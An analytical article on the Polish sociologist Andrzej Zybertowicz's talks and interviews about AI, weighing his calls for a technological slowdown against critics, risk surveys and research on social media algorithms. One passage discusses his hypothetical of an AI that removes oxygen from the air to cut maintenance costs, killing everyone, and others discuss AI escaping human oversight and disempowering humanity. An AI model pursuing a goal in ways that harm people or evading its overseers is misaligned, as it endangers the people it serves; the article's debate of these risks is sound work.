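# Andrzej Zybertowicz's interviews, podcasts and talks on artificial intelligence

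## Who Zybertowicz is, and his early calls to slow technology down (to 2023)

Andrzej Zybertowicz is a Polish sociologist and a former adviser to President Andrzej Duda. Since at least 2015 he has argued that digital technology is changing the world faster than people can understand or control it, and over the past decade artificial intelligence has become central to that argument. He makes it largely in newspaper interviews, podcasts, panel debates and two book-length interviews. Some of these conversations are available only in a reporter's paraphrase or a short summary, so his exact words are not always known.

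*prof. Andrzej Zybertowicz*, the Polish news site Dziennik.pl's page of stories about him, describes him as a presidential adviser in December 2016 and still in September 2024. Duda was president from 6 August 2015 to 6 August 2025. Zybertowicz was a "social adviser", which in Polish public offices usually means an unpaid one. By November 2020 he was also advising the head of the National Security Bureau, which supports the president on defence, according to *Notatka z II Forum Geopolitycznego w Łodzi* (Klepek, 2020), a report on a debate in the city of Łódź. It is unclear exactly when he began and stopped advising Duda, or whether he went on to advise Duda's successor, Karol Nawrocki.

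Three of his books matter here. He wrote *Samobójstwo Oświecenia? Jak neuronauka i nowe technologie pustoszą ludzki świat* ("The Suicide of the Enlightenment? How Neuroscience and New Technologies Lay Waste to the Human World"; Kraków, 2015) with Maciej Gurtowski, Katarzyna Tamborska, Mateusz Trawiński and Jan Waszewski. *Cyber kontra real. Cywilizacja w techno-pułapce* ("Cyber versus Real: Civilization in a Techno-Trap"), from 2022, is a book-length interview by Jarema Piekutowski. *AI Eksploracja. Andrzej Zybertowicz odpowiada Katarzynie Zybertowicz* ("AI Exploration: Andrzej Zybertowicz Answers Katarzyna Zybertowicz"), which the press calls *AI Eksploracja*, dates from 2024. *Cyfrowa dżuma* ("Digital Plague"), which the two wrote on the same subject, appeared in the weekly *Sieci* in September 2026.

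### The Enlightenment's broken promise

Zybertowicz developed the argument he brought to AI before he became interested in the technology. It challenges the belief that more knowledge improves human life more or less by itself, which he traces to the Enlightenment, the eighteenth-century movement that put its trust in reason. Early in the 2015 book, he writes that a process has begun which, in its milder form, may rob people of the ability to understand their own fate. That would be the "suicide" of the title. In its extreme form, he writes, the process may destroy humanity. He was therefore writing about possible extinction well before he began giving interviewers estimates of its odds.

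The fullest early account of Zybertowicz's reasoning comes from a reviewer, the sociologist of culture Sławomir Magala, in *Im mądrzej, tym głupiej* ("The Wiser, the Stupider", 2016). In Magala's reconstruction, Zybertowicz agrees with the economist Friedrich Hayek and the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead that civilization advances because people can rely on routines without having to think them through. Digital automation extends this to things that people used to control consciously, which worries him. He calls the networked computer the first tool more powerful than its user. He also takes from Hayek the warning that anyone who uses new technology to design a whole social order will produce unintended side effects, some of them dangerous. He asks who is supervising the transformation as a whole, and whether there are kinds of thinking, or of dealings between people, that nobody should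 automate because they make up the core of being human.

Magala contrasts this with the view of the British science writer Matt Ridley, who often points out that millions of people cooperate to make a computer mouse, though none of them knows how to make one from start to finish. This delights Ridley but alarms Zybertowicz. Ridley's example is a problem for Zybertowicz because the division of labour put most people in that position long before computers existed, and mostly to their benefit. To justify his alarm, he needs a further premise, that digital systems take over judgement as well as production. He argues for it in the chapter on automation, which Magala thought was the stronger part of the book.

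The book's other main thesis is that although religion has no monopoly on defining what is good, a society cannot maintain a minimum of decency without it. The Toruń sociologists, as Magala calls the group after their city, conclude from the two theses that society should slow the growth of both knowledge and technology.

Magala, who says he attended the same doctoral classes in Poznań as Zybertowicz, was a friendly reader. He judged the programme ambitious but not crazy, and feasible, though not all at once. Although Zybertowicz advised a conservative president, Magala placed his criticism of corporations and elites close to that of the left-wing Frankfurt School. But he thought the claim that marketing based on neuroscience could programme artificial needs into whole populations had not been shown to be true. He suspected that Zybertowicz had turned to automation because the warnings about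 neuroscience were not convincing enough. He also wanted more on how Google's profiling sorts people into closed compartments.

Zybertowicz put the argument more compactly in *Andrzej Zybertowicz*, an interview with Czesław Domarecki for the Polish journal *Teologia Polityczna*. The full text survives without a date, but it cites the 2015 book, so it is later than that. Domarecki asked him why liberal democracy seemed to be losing strength. He answered that the Enlightenment had promised that once people got rid of gods and superstitions, science would make the world comprehensible and technology would bring it under control. In his view, neither promise has come true. Science changes the world as it studies it, and new layers keep receding like a horizon. People also hand over more and more of their thinking to automated systems, which he considers directly contrary to the Enlightenment's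 motto, *sapere aude*, "dare to know".

His best example concerns what he calls "post-voting democracy". Some people suggest that purchases, likes and app downloads are a more honest guide than ballots to what citizens want, so a computer could add them up and work out the right reforms. Zybertowicz replies that any such system has to pick a few streams from a vast amount of data and give some more weight than others, and that this choice is arbitrary. He points to published work on biased algorithms, including ones that rate teachers, and notes that unstated assumptions can bias a system even if nobody built it to serve an interest. His argument is sound and does not depend on any forecast about AI.

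Other parts of the interview are weaker. He says that many people, perhaps most, lack either the genes or the social surroundings for reflective, many-levelled thinking, but offers no evidence for the genetic claim. He also concedes that most people in most eras found the world incomprehensible, and that most people only need to understand the part of life they deal with daily. If that is right, digital technology can't be the reason most people don't understand the world. The loss may instead be one of control, or of institutions' ability to understand things on everyone's behalf, and the argument would be clearer if he said which. To his credit, he admits that he knows of no tested model that could distinguish a passing crisis of liberal democracy from its end.

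### Abstinence, enclaves and a car on a winding road

In the same conversation he proposed two remedies. The first was a technological moratorium, a general slowdown that would let society catch up. He said innovation must stop being "our idol". He did not say who would declare the moratorium or which technologies it would cover, though he singled out connecting every kind of object to the internet as something to slow. The second remedy was to build institutions and whole areas of life deliberately cut off from the network, and to make living offline fashionable, as the slow-living movement had done with an unhurried life.

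He took the second idea to an international audience on 10 October 2017, at the Cybersec conference in Kraków, where EUobserver reported that he called for "cyber-free social institutions". *Humans must learn digital abstinence, to protect ourselves*, a Euronews report (Harris, 2017), quotes him as saying there that regulation should begin with people's own minds: "We should learn and teach digital abstinence." He wanted to get rid of all addictive technology. He also rejected what he called the myth that AI becomes dangerous only once it is conscious and surpasses all human abilities. "It can bring disastrous effects when built on a moderate level," he said.

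Aleksandra Przegalińska-Skierkowska, an AI researcher at Kozminski University in Warsaw, answered him. People are "addictive animals", she said, and would find something else to be addicted to if technology were missing. She would rather teach children from an early age how technology works, for example through classes that explain hate speech and how to defend oneself against it. She objected to his remedy but, as quoted, did not dispute that AI of moderate ability could do harm. The report supplies little evidence either way on that question. It cites a finding that people touch their phones 2,617 times a day, which measures use rather than harm, and a study linking the devices to distraction and poorer thinking, but neither is specifically about AI.

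Zybertowicz's proposed moratorium reached a foreign newspaper on 19 June 2020, when the Italian daily *La Repubblica* ran an interview with him under a headline that translates as "Dear supporters of the Enlightenment, you have lost. Now it's our turn." Dziennik.pl published a brief summary the same day. In it, he compares the world to a car racing along a winding road and says it has to stop. The Polish headline, however, says he proposed a moratorium on the *acceleration* of technology, a milder measure that would still let technology advance at a steady pace. The summary does not make clear which he meant, nor does it specify which technologies should be halted or who should halt them.

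Five months later, in Łódź, he defended his outlook against Maciej Kawecki, a lawyer who had coordinated Poland's data protection reform, and Jan Zygmuntowski, an economist who had founded the think tank Instrat. In Klepek's paraphrase, Zybertowicz said that people are trapped in ignorance and that only a "parachute", a conservative outlook built on tried institutions, can save them. He expected a phase of civilizational chaos followed by technological totalitarianism, and accused global corporations of trying to deepen the world's dependence on technology. He said Poland should not let Google or any other company set its own rules for operating in the country.

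Zygmuntowski accepted the parachute but wanted it backed by "hard" Polish and European law. He thought citizens should use new technology for their own ends, since clinging to old solutions blinds people to new challenges. Kawecki thought the advantages outweighed the drawbacks. He argued that technology had been transforming life since the eighteenth century, and that data analysis was helping to fight the coronavirus and biotechnology was helping cancer patients. Zybertowicz feared that healing could serve as an excuse for other purposes, and said that corporations concentrate on the rare diseases of the rich. His claim was poorly timed, because Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca all reported successful vaccine trials that month against the coronavirus, which was killing people worldwide.

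The debate ended on their main disagreement. Kawecki said he was calm about the future because humanity has mechanisms of self-preservation. Zybertowicz replied that modern communication technologies could switch those mechanisms off. If he is right, the long record of societies adapting to machines offers little reassurance, because these machines affect the ability to adapt itself. He had made the same argument in his 2015 book, and Kawecki's historical examples do not answer it. But Zybertowicz claimed only that this could happen, and in the paraphrase he gives no way to tell whether it had begun.

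### The Great Slowdown and the pause letter

*Cyber kontra real* named the moratorium the Great Slowdown and described it in a little more detail. In *Wojna, której nie widać?* ("The War You Can't See?"), the media scholar Klaudia Rosińska (2023) goes through the book chapter by chapter and quotes it at length, with page references. In the first chapter, Zybertowicz calls techno-enthusiasm, his name for uncritical trust in technical progress, the most dangerous ideology in today's world. Later he says that the decline of liberal democracy cannot be stopped without three things: filters on the poisoned "infosphere" (the information environment in which a society forms its beliefs), a check on unbridled innovation, and a moratorium that lets humanity work out what is happening to it.

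Rosińska explains that the Slowdown would keep technology within fixed, conservative limits, at least for a period of renewal, without stopping development altogether. Zybertowicz compares these to the limits of the body, such as memory capacity or bone hardness. He argues that if human enhancement shifts some of these bodily limits, many other processes get out of sync and people understand even less, so development must not go ahead in too many fields at once.

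His often-repeated remark that "Big Tech's leaders want to be gods" also comes from this book. Rosińska quotes it, citing page 50 of *Cyber kontra real*, so he said it to Piekutowski in or before 2022, in a conversation about digital technology in general. Big Tech means the few largest technology companies. He goes on to say that being the richest is not enough for their leaders, and that they will become true gods only when they have made everyone happy. The quoted lines give no evidence for this interpretation of their motives.

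Zybertowicz was gloomy about how the Slowdown would come about. He told Piekutowski that humanity is not enlightened enough to reach a consensus on it through scientific analysis and open democratic negotiation. Someone would first have to use AI to set off an irresponsible war with far more victims than the coronavirus had claimed. Rosińska found the idea of slowing down "radically rational", but thought it became much closer to fantasy once one asked how it would happen and under whose control. She also thought he had overlooked the space race, which she considered the greatest obstacle to slowing down. She missed practical advice most, and wrote that it is not enough to say that things are bad and stop there.

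In March 2023 a much narrower proposal made headlines around the world. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose the pause if the laboratories did not agree to it quickly. Zybertowicz had already asked for a brake in the 2015 book, and his appeal in *La Repubblica* came almost three years before the letter, but his proposals differed from the institute's.

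The letter did not cover existing systems, most AI research or any other technology. It specified who should pause, the threshold for what to pause and a minimum length, so anyone with access to the laboratories' records could check whether they had complied. The Great Slowdown, as Zybertowicz described it, has no list of what must wait and no authority to decide, so nobody could check compliance. But its breadth follows from his diagnosis. If the damage comes from phones, social networks and automation accumulating faster than people can absorb them, half a year without a larger language model would do little to reduce it.

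No leading laboratory announced a pause during the six months. This fits his low opinion of what analysis and negotiation can achieve, but it is not evidence for or against his other prediction, that a catastrophe would bring people to their senses.

On 6 July 2023, before those six months were over, he gave an interview in English to Piotr Mateusz Bobołowicz for *The Political Periscope*, a podcast of the Warsaw station Radio Wnet. The written record is a programme note of a few lines, which introduces him as an "expert on the AI" and a security adviser to the president. According to the note, he spoke about AI's potential risks and the need for more caution, since there will be nowhere to run from its spread around the globe. The note mentions neither the letter nor a moratorium.

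## The 2024 dispute over whether AI could destroy humanity

In 2024 Maciej Michalewski, head of the recruitment-software company Element, watched a talk in which Zybertowicz argued that AI could wipe out humanity. He was reluctant to watch it because he had already heard plenty of gloomy visions, but members of an online community for users of AI tools persuaded him. He then published a reply, *AI: Humanity's Doom or Salvation?* (2024), which addresses about twenty of Zybertowicz's statements one by one and disputes nearly all of them.

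The reply is the only known account of the talk. Michalewski gives no title, date or venue for it, and searches have not found the recording. He says he reproduces the statements "more or less accurately", so they are an opponent's paraphrases, without the reasoning that connected them. On 6 June 2024 he added that Zybertowicz had responded and that he had answered in turn, and referred readers to a thread on X. The number in the thread's address dates its first post to 6 May, so the talk probably took place that spring or earlier. The thread is not openly readable and Michalewski does not summarize it, so Zybertowicz may already have addressed some of the objections below.

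### The case for alarm

The argument starts from the claim that AI systems are black boxes, meaning that even their makers can't follow in detail how they work inside. The Polish economist Jakub Growiec made the same point a year later in *The Best of All Possible Worlds* (2025), writing that nobody truly understands or controls what happens inside these networks, while their abilities keep improving. This combination is serious because people who can't inspect a system learn about its faults from its behaviour, and the faults of a more powerful system may do more harm.

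Zybertowicz added two reasons why such a fault would spread. Anyone can copy digital technology without limit, and AI, he said, is the only technology able to copy itself. Digital systems also reach every layer of social life. A defect in software that banks, hospitals and power grids all run is in all of them at once. This is presumably why he said AI carries systemic risk, a danger to civilization as a whole.

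He gave the example of an AI asked how to cut the cost of maintaining its own infrastructure. It works out that equipment would corrode more slowly without oxygen in the air, so one solution is to remove the oxygen, which would kill everyone. The deaths would be an unintended result of instructions that covered costs but not people's need to breathe. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a similar example of an AI that uses up much of the atmosphere's oxygen while making the oceans less acidic.

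Zybertowicz's version is a poor forecast. The atmosphere holds about a million billion tonnes of oxygen, and an AI trying to save money would paint the equipment or seal it in nitrogen. But the story does show how an unstated assumption can make an instruction dangerous.

He also offered a standard for people who find such stories far-fetched. Aircraft manufacturers, he said, would not release a model that had a 10% risk of catastrophe. On this view, the burden of proof is on developers to show that their systems are safe before release, not on critics to show that disaster is likely. The comparison would still hold if the risk were far below 10%, because aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours.

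According to Michalewski, Zybertowicz spent the rest of the talk on why nobody holds AI to that standard. He blamed techno-enthusiasts for a smokescreen that keeps humanity from calmly examining the state of its civilization, and called them a poorly paid army that helps corporations escape regulation. He said the gifted young engineers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have too little experience of society to realize that they are playing with matches in a powder magazine.

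*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, gives some support to the remark about engineers. It found that many of the experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. Ignorance does not explain what their employers do, though. In May 2023 many of the field's best-known figures, including DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

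In Zybertowicz's view, if neither engineers nor the public will listen to argument, a catastrophe caused by AI would have to persuade them. It could be neither too weak nor too strong, because people would ignore a small accident and a large enough one would leave nobody to learn from it. He had told Piekutowski something similar by 2022, when he said that an AI-driven war would have to come before any consensus on slowing down, but that version had no upper limit.

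### Where the 10% comes from

Michalewski reports two different claims that involve the number ten. One is that at least 10% of researchers see a serious risk of AI eliminating humans. The other is the aircraft comparison, which needs a probability, and the share of researchers who are worried does not provide one. If one engineer in ten worried about a crash, the chance of a crash could still be tiny. Zybertowicz may have confused the two claims, or Michalewski may have done so while taking notes. Michalewski objected that nobody knows who calculated the 10% or how. He doubted that anyone had, because he considers the risk "incalculable".

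Nobody has calculated it, but AI researchers have given estimates in several surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the survey closest in time to the talk, conducted in 2023 with 2,778 researchers. Each participant got one of three similar questions about the chance of human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That wording is broader than Zybertowicz's claim because it includes a future in which people survive but no longer decide anything important.

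When the question was about future AI advances in general, the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, from 1,321 responses, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high numbers. The median was also 5% when the question covered only the next 100 years, and 10% when it was about humans being unable to control advanced AI.

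Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, put the chance at 10% or more. The claim about researchers was therefore true, but it greatly understated their share. As a probability, 10% matches the typical answer to the question about control and is twice the typical answer to the other two.

The aircraft comparison had circulated for about a year. In March 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin opened an essay in *The New York Times* by asking readers to imagine boarding an aircraft when half the engineers who built it say there is a 10% chance it will crash. They took the number from an earlier survey in the same series and wrote that its organizers had questioned more than 700 researchers. Only 162 of those researchers had answered the question that produced the 10%. Zybertowicz probably got the comparison from them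 or from someone who repeated it. In his version the manufacturer faces the decision instead of the passenger.

AI researchers' estimates of the risk of extinction vary widely because they have no past cases to draw on, whereas aircraft engineers can base their estimates on tests and a long record of crashes. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, another prominent researcher, who thinks it is effectively zero. The answers also depend heavily on who is asked. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's median answer was around 50%, compared with 5% among researchers who had been asked a very similar question.

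Michalewski was right that the 10% is not a measurement, but that does not make his position right, because no regulator would certify an aircraft whose engineers disagreed this much about whether it would crash. If the risk cannot be calculated, the aircraft comparison is an even stronger argument against releasing the technology.

### Michalewski's replies

Michalewski concedes at the start that nobody knows the future, that he is aware of many of the risks Zybertowicz mentions, and that some pessimism is useful. But he argues that catastrophe is the less probable outcome and that slowing technology down would itself do harm.

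He answers the point about black boxes by saying that human brains are black boxes too. Whether a stronger intelligence is safe, he says, doesn't depend on whether people can see inside it, and AI may one day help explain both human and artificial neural networks. He is right that opacity does not prove danger. But people get along with other people's brains because they have long experience of them and because no single brain is very powerful. They can also use courts, elections and dismissals to deal with people who turn out badly. None of this is likely to work on a system much more intelligent than its overseers. The possibility that AI will eventually explain these networks is a reason to wait until it has.

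His reply about copying is correct. AI is not the only self-copying technology, since laboratories cultivate viruses, bacteria and fungi, which also replicate. But this offers little reassurance, because the ability to copy itself is what makes a harmful virus so dangerous.

Another version of the comparison is a stronger objection to Zybertowicz's view. During the event, someone asked him twice why he was pessimistic about controlling AI when humanity manages to control biological weapons. This was probably the best question he was asked, but by Michalewski's account he talked both times about chemical weapons, which, unlike pathogens, do not multiply. He could have pointed out that AI is enormously profitable, while biological weapons earn their owners nothing. He could also have pointed out that biological weapons have not been controlled very well, since the Soviet Union signed the 1972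 ban on them and then ran a large secret programme to make them.

Michalewski also denies that systemic risk is new. He lists work with pathogens, nuclear energy, new chemicals, financial crises and war, and says that people have always found ways to keep such dangers from annihilating humanity. But only survivors can make that observation, whatever the odds of survival were. People have also survived disasters they could not prevent. Nobody at the time found a way to stop the Black Death, for example. In their written piece of September 2026, Zybertowicz and Zybertowicz quote the historian Barbara Tuchman as saying that it killed a third of the people living between India and Iceland.

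Zybertowicz has since explained better how AI differs from the other items on such a list. In another written piece, *Czym jest i będzie XXI wiek w dziedzinie nowych technologii* ("What the 21st Century Is and Will Be in the Field of New Technologies"), he suggests that AI may become the greatest multiplier of other threats. If so, the fact that war and pandemics are old is no reason to dismiss the threat from AI, which could make both worse.

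The two also disagree about whether AI would look after people. Zybertowicz said that AI cannot be the guardian of human nature, because there is no such thing as human nature. Michalewski reasonably replied that nobody needs a definition of it to be kind, and that a higher intelligence can care for a lower one as people care for dogs. But people bred dogs to be their companions, and they treat pigs and chickens very differently. Even living as the contented pets of an AI would be a poor outcome for humanity, and would arguably count as permanent disempowerment in the terms Grace and colleagues used.

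He adds that humans have wiped out relatively few of the millions of species on Earth, and did so through irresponsibility and thoughtlessness rather than on purpose. He intends this as reassurance, but people in the oxygen story also die without anyone meaning them harm. His remaining argument is that AI feeds on information and will want a diverse world because such a world produces more of it. He gives no evidence that AI would want this, and wanting information would not necessarily lead it to keep people alive or free.

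### Safeguards and the cost of delay

Michalewski responds most directly to the oxygen example, which he calls absurd because it leaves out the safeguards that, he says, humanity always builds into risky new technologies. He cites the containment of pathogens in laboratories, the restrictions on chemical weapons, and the Manhattan Project, where leading scientists examined the risks of the first nuclear test and judged them acceptable. He admits that containment sometimes fails, but attributes this to imperfect safeguards rather than indifference to the risk.

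Two of these examples support Michalewski's argument less well than he thinks. The Manhattan Project physicists could estimate whether a nuclear explosion would set the atmosphere on fire because they understood the reactions involved, but Michalewski himself says that nobody can calculate the risk from AI. The ban on using chemical weapons in war came in 1925, after armies had already gassed each other in the First World War. The Manhattan Project is also hard to reconcile with his defence of the DeepMind engineers. Its physicists assessed the danger themselves, but he says that thinking about catastrophes is not the engineers' role and wants company managers and governments to do it.

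Michalewski is right that laboratories take precautions against the escape of pathogens, but his admission that these sometimes fail matters more than he allows. In 2004 the SARS coronavirus escaped from a virology institute in Beijing. Nine people fell ill and one died. This was far from extinction, but it shows that precautions don't guarantee safety. In their September 2026 piece, Zybertowicz and Zybertowicz wrote that the greatest threat is a technological race "without sufficient safeguards". The word "sufficient" makes this claim much stronger than the oxygen story, because it doesn't require developers to have forgotten about safety.

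Michalewski also raises the harm of slowing down, comparing techno-pessimism to telling a child dying of cancer that we are not doing everything we can because we have terrifying visions of the future. The comparison is manipulative, but the argument behind it is serious. If AI speeds up medicine, a delay will lead to deaths, and nothing in Michalewski's account of the talk suggests that Zybertowicz considered them. Zybertowicz had been just as dismissive in Łódź in 2020, when Kawecki brought up medical progress.

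Whether slowing AI development is worthwhile depends on how much safer it would make AI, if at all, and neither man gives any evidence on this. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. With some eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save about 80 million lives on average. A one-year delay that achieved this would be worth having even if AI could have prevented every death in that year, but a delay that did not make AI safer would only lead to more deaths.

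They are closer on regulation than their tone suggests. Michalewski accepts that some procedures and rules are necessary and says he does not advocate "zero oversight", though he wants as little of it as possible. He wants development to be both safe and as fast as possible, but does not say which should take priority when the two conflict. His position is as vague as the Great Slowdown, which never specified what had to wait.

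Several of Michalewski's other replies change the subject. When Zybertowicz says that democracies provide a minimum of control over those in power, Michalewski complains about officials and red tape, which concern the state's control over companies. He answers the smokescreen charge by pointing out that anyone can download and study the models that Meta and X have released, but having a copy of a model doesn't make its workings transparent. When Zybertowicz says that something is structurally poisoning the infosphere, Michalewski replies that the Church, Hitler and Stalin did worse and that free speech now allows quick corrections. The comparison doesn't show that today's damage is small, and he offers no evidence that the corrections work.

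Michalewski's objection is stronger on Joseph Ratzinger, the later Pope Benedict XVI. Zybertowicz credited Ratzinger with predicting that the digital revolution would lead to treating the individual as a set of numbers. Michalewski answers that large organizations have always done this, whether they kept their records on clay tablets or on a blockchain. To defend his point, Zybertowicz would have to explain what computers add.

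### The warning catastrophe

Michalewski considers it naive to hope that a moderate catastrophe would bring people to their senses. He says that hardly a century has passed without one, in the form of war, and that wars have taught humanity nothing. This contradicts his argument about safeguards, in which he had just counted the restrictions on chemical weapons as a success. Those restrictions are hard to explain if people learn nothing from catastrophes. The historical record partly supports each man. After the First World War, governments agreed not to use poison gas, and armies largely avoided using it in battle during the Second, but governments kept producing it and kept going to war.

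The difficulty with Zybertowicz's idea is that nobody can choose the size of the disaster. It is also unclear from the paraphrase whether he was predicting that only a catastrophe would work or saying that the world needs one, which would be much harder to defend. His idea also fits badly with his essay on the 21st century, where he writes that information technologies have degraded the infosphere so far that civilization can no longer recognize and solve its own problems. A civilization in that state might not recognize the disaster as a warning. People could spend years arguing about whether AI had caused it, while the companies went on building AI.

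## The harm he says digital technology has already done (2024 to spring 2025)

The talk that Michalewski answered was mostly about a possible future disaster. Over the following year, Zybertowicz also spoke about damage he thinks digital technology has already done. The fullest record comes from a lecture and an interview he gave in Skierniewice, a town in central Poland, in March 2025. The only written records of his broadcasts from this period are short announcements.

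On 18 September 2024 Dziennik.pl released "AI niszczy nasze życie" ("AI is destroying our lives"), a video interview with him hosted by Piotr Nowak in its series *Jest temat* ("There's a Topic"). In a one-line description, the site asks whether a dystopia like those in *Black Mirror*, a British television series about technology gone wrong, is coming true before our eyes. The title puts the harm in the present, but it may not be his wording, since editors usually write headlines.

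On 13 December he appeared on the YouTube channel of the Institute of National Remembrance (IPN), a state body that investigates Nazi and communist crimes. Krzysztof Świątek interviewed him for the series *Historia toczy się dziś* ("History Is Happening Today"). In its announcement, IPN (2024) promised questions about whether new technologies would help or threaten people, whether AI would compete with human intelligence, and whether someone might use technology for a mass attack, as people had used weapons in the past. The announcement does not give his answers.

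A third conversation, Deliberatio's 55-minute episode *The problematic nature of the digital age*, covers technological development and the consequences of the digital revolution. The episode is undated, but Zybertowicz appears in the programme note as an adviser to President Duda, so it is probably from Duda's presidency.

### What he said in Skierniewice

Paweł Sałek, a member of parliament, organized the lecture, which took place on 12 March 2025 at the town's Stefan Batory Academy of Applied Sciences. Zybertowicz began by asking whether anyone in the audience had dreamed about artificial intelligence lately. Two days later, the local portal eglos.pl published *Prof. Zybertowicz w Skierniewicach* (Wójcik-Brzezińska, 2025), an account of the evening followed by an interview.

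The interview is better evidence of his views than the account of the lecture because it gives his answers in full sentences under each question, though the portal inserted editorial notes into them and got the titles of both his books slightly wrong. In the account of the lecture, it is often hard to tell his claims from the reporter's. For example, it includes the suggestion that AI could review scientific papers and so give scholars more time for research, but attributes this to people in the scientific community rather than to him.

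The most lurid quotations come from Wójcik-Brzezińska's account of the lecture. In one, he says that children "are no longer people" but a product of corporate behavioural engineering. In the same paragraph, she writes that he used data on declining mental abilities to prove that TikTok and Instagram create "digital zombies", but she gives none of the data. She also reports that he called children "little devils", which she takes to show how strongly algorithms affect them, and that he called them innocent. In the headline, he urges people to cut off the techno-enthusiasts' oxygen. None of this language appears in the interview. He may well have used it on stage, where speakers exaggerate, but it would be unfair to treat it as his considered view.

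His underlying argument is much more sober. He said that AI affects the world in three ways: through ChatGPT and similar language models, through smartphones, which people now see the world through, and through the algorithms that run social media. This broad definition lets him blame AI for harm that began years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Most of the lecture, as reported, was about the algorithms and the phones.

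The harm starts with advertising, because social media owners earn money when people see advertisements and so want them to stay on their platforms as long as possible. The algorithms that choose what each person sees therefore favour whatever holds attention, and scandalous, exciting and often untrue stories do this better than calm, factual ones. Shallow material reaches more people than careful material, and false information spreads faster than the truth. People whose authority rests on knowledge and experience lose influence, and public debate becomes distorted. Meanwhile, people get used to letting algorithms decide things for them, and lose their intuition and ability to think critically.

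He thinks digital technology affects children most because they are still forming their identities. Phones, games and apps take up the attention that family, school and culture used to get, and children then model themselves on global subcultures and commercial patterns instead of the people around them. He said children work for businesses they know nothing about, presumably because their attention and data earn those businesses money. He also asked whether Polish culture would survive, turning a line from *Konrad Wallenrod*, by the Romantic poet Adam Mickiewicz, into a question. The original line is a confident statement that song will survive unharmed when fire and thieves have destroyed everything else.

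This argument is stronger than his earlier remark that Big Tech's leaders want to be gods, because it requires only that they want to sell advertising.

### How well the mechanism holds up

Researchers have tested several of these steps, and the claim about exciting content has good support. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues compared what Twitter's algorithm showed people with what they would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm showed them more angry posts and more posts hostile to their political opponents. It also did not show them the political posts they said they preferred, which suggests that holding people's attention is different from giving them what they want.

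Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral found in *The Spread of True and False News Online* (2018) that false news spread faster than true news on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. The difference remained when they removed automated accounts from the data, and they attributed it to people being more likely to share false stories than true ones. Changing the algorithms may therefore achieve less than Zybertowicz expects.

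An experiment during the 2020 American election supports the same conclusion. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, as Zybertowicz's account of the business would predict. But they saw more material from untrustworthy sources, and their political attitudes barely changed. Three months is too short to undo years of habit, so the experiment does not rule out slower effects on a whole society.

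Leaving a platform had clearer effects. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to give up Facebook for four weeks. The participants became slightly happier and less politically polarized, but knew less about the news. They also spent more time with friends and family, which supports Zybertowicz's claim that these platforms displace other relationships. All of them were adults, so the study provides little evidence about his most serious claim, that phones are changing how children grow up.

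Wójcik-Brzezińska asks whether banning smartphones in schools would rescue children, but does not report Zybertowicz's answer. A ban may do less than people hope. Victoria Goodyear and colleagues (2025) compared 30 English secondary schools and found that pupils' mental wellbeing was no better at schools that restricted phones. Those pupils used their phones less at school but not significantly less overall.

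### Technological and civilizational progress

The interviewer began by calling AI an enormous advance for civilization, and Zybertowicz disagreed. He called it technological progress, meaning that it lets people do things they could not do before, and treated whether civilization is better off as a separate question. He mentioned medical diagnosis and more efficient energy transmission as good uses of AI, but said that the digital revolution as a whole had done "more harm than good".

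The distinction is sound. Lead in petrol, for example, made engines run better but poisoned people for decades, so it was progress of the first kind only. But he does not say what would count as civilizational progress, or how he weighed the harms against the benefits. In the lecture he listed overloaded minds, worse science and isolated communities as harms. A fair accounting would also have to include benefits such as cheap calls to relatives abroad and the mobile payments that brought banking to millions of people in poor countries.

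His clearest evidence was about science. He told the interviewer that research in *Nature* showed that the number of breakthrough discoveries had been falling for 50 years. He was almost certainly referring to *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023), which analysed 45 million papers and millions of patents from six decades.

They measured how far each study broke with earlier work by looking at which papers cited it over the next five years. A study gets one point for each later paper that cites it but none of the older works in its reference list, because it has apparently replaced them. It loses a point for each later paper that cites both the study and any of those older works, because it has built on them. A later paper that cites only the older works counts as zero. The score is the average of these points, so it runs from −1 to 1. If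 six of ten later papers cite only the study, two cite both and two cite only the older works, the score is (6 − 2) / 10, or 0.4.

The University of Arizona's *Science and technology are becoming less disruptive* (2023) shows that the average score fell across all major fields of science and technology. Park and colleagues also counted the most disruptive papers separately and found that their number had stayed roughly the same. Zybertowicz's version is therefore wrong, because by this measure the number of breakthroughs did not fall, although they became a smaller share of a rapidly growing number of papers. Park himself told the news agency AFP that "we're not getting any less innovative as a species", and mentioned the mRNA vaccines against the coronavirus and the detection of gravitational waves in 2015.

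Even the fall in the average is disputed. Vincent Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts Are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, pointed out that some papers appear in the database with no references, usually because the record is incomplete. Later citations to those missing references can't be counted, so such a paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as someone cites it. These gaps are more common among older papers, so the average would have fallen as the records improved even if science had stayed the same. The original team has replied that the decline remains after allowing for this.

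Zybertowicz's criticism of academic life still holds up fairly well after the correction. In the lecture he blamed the system that rewards Polish scholars with points and grants for publishing many papers, often poor ones. If far more papers produce about the same number of breakthroughs, many of the extra papers add little. AFP's *Rate of scientific breakthroughs* (2023) quotes the historian Jérôme Lamy, who was not involved in the research, making a similar complaint about the pressure to publish and about academics "forced to slice up their papers".

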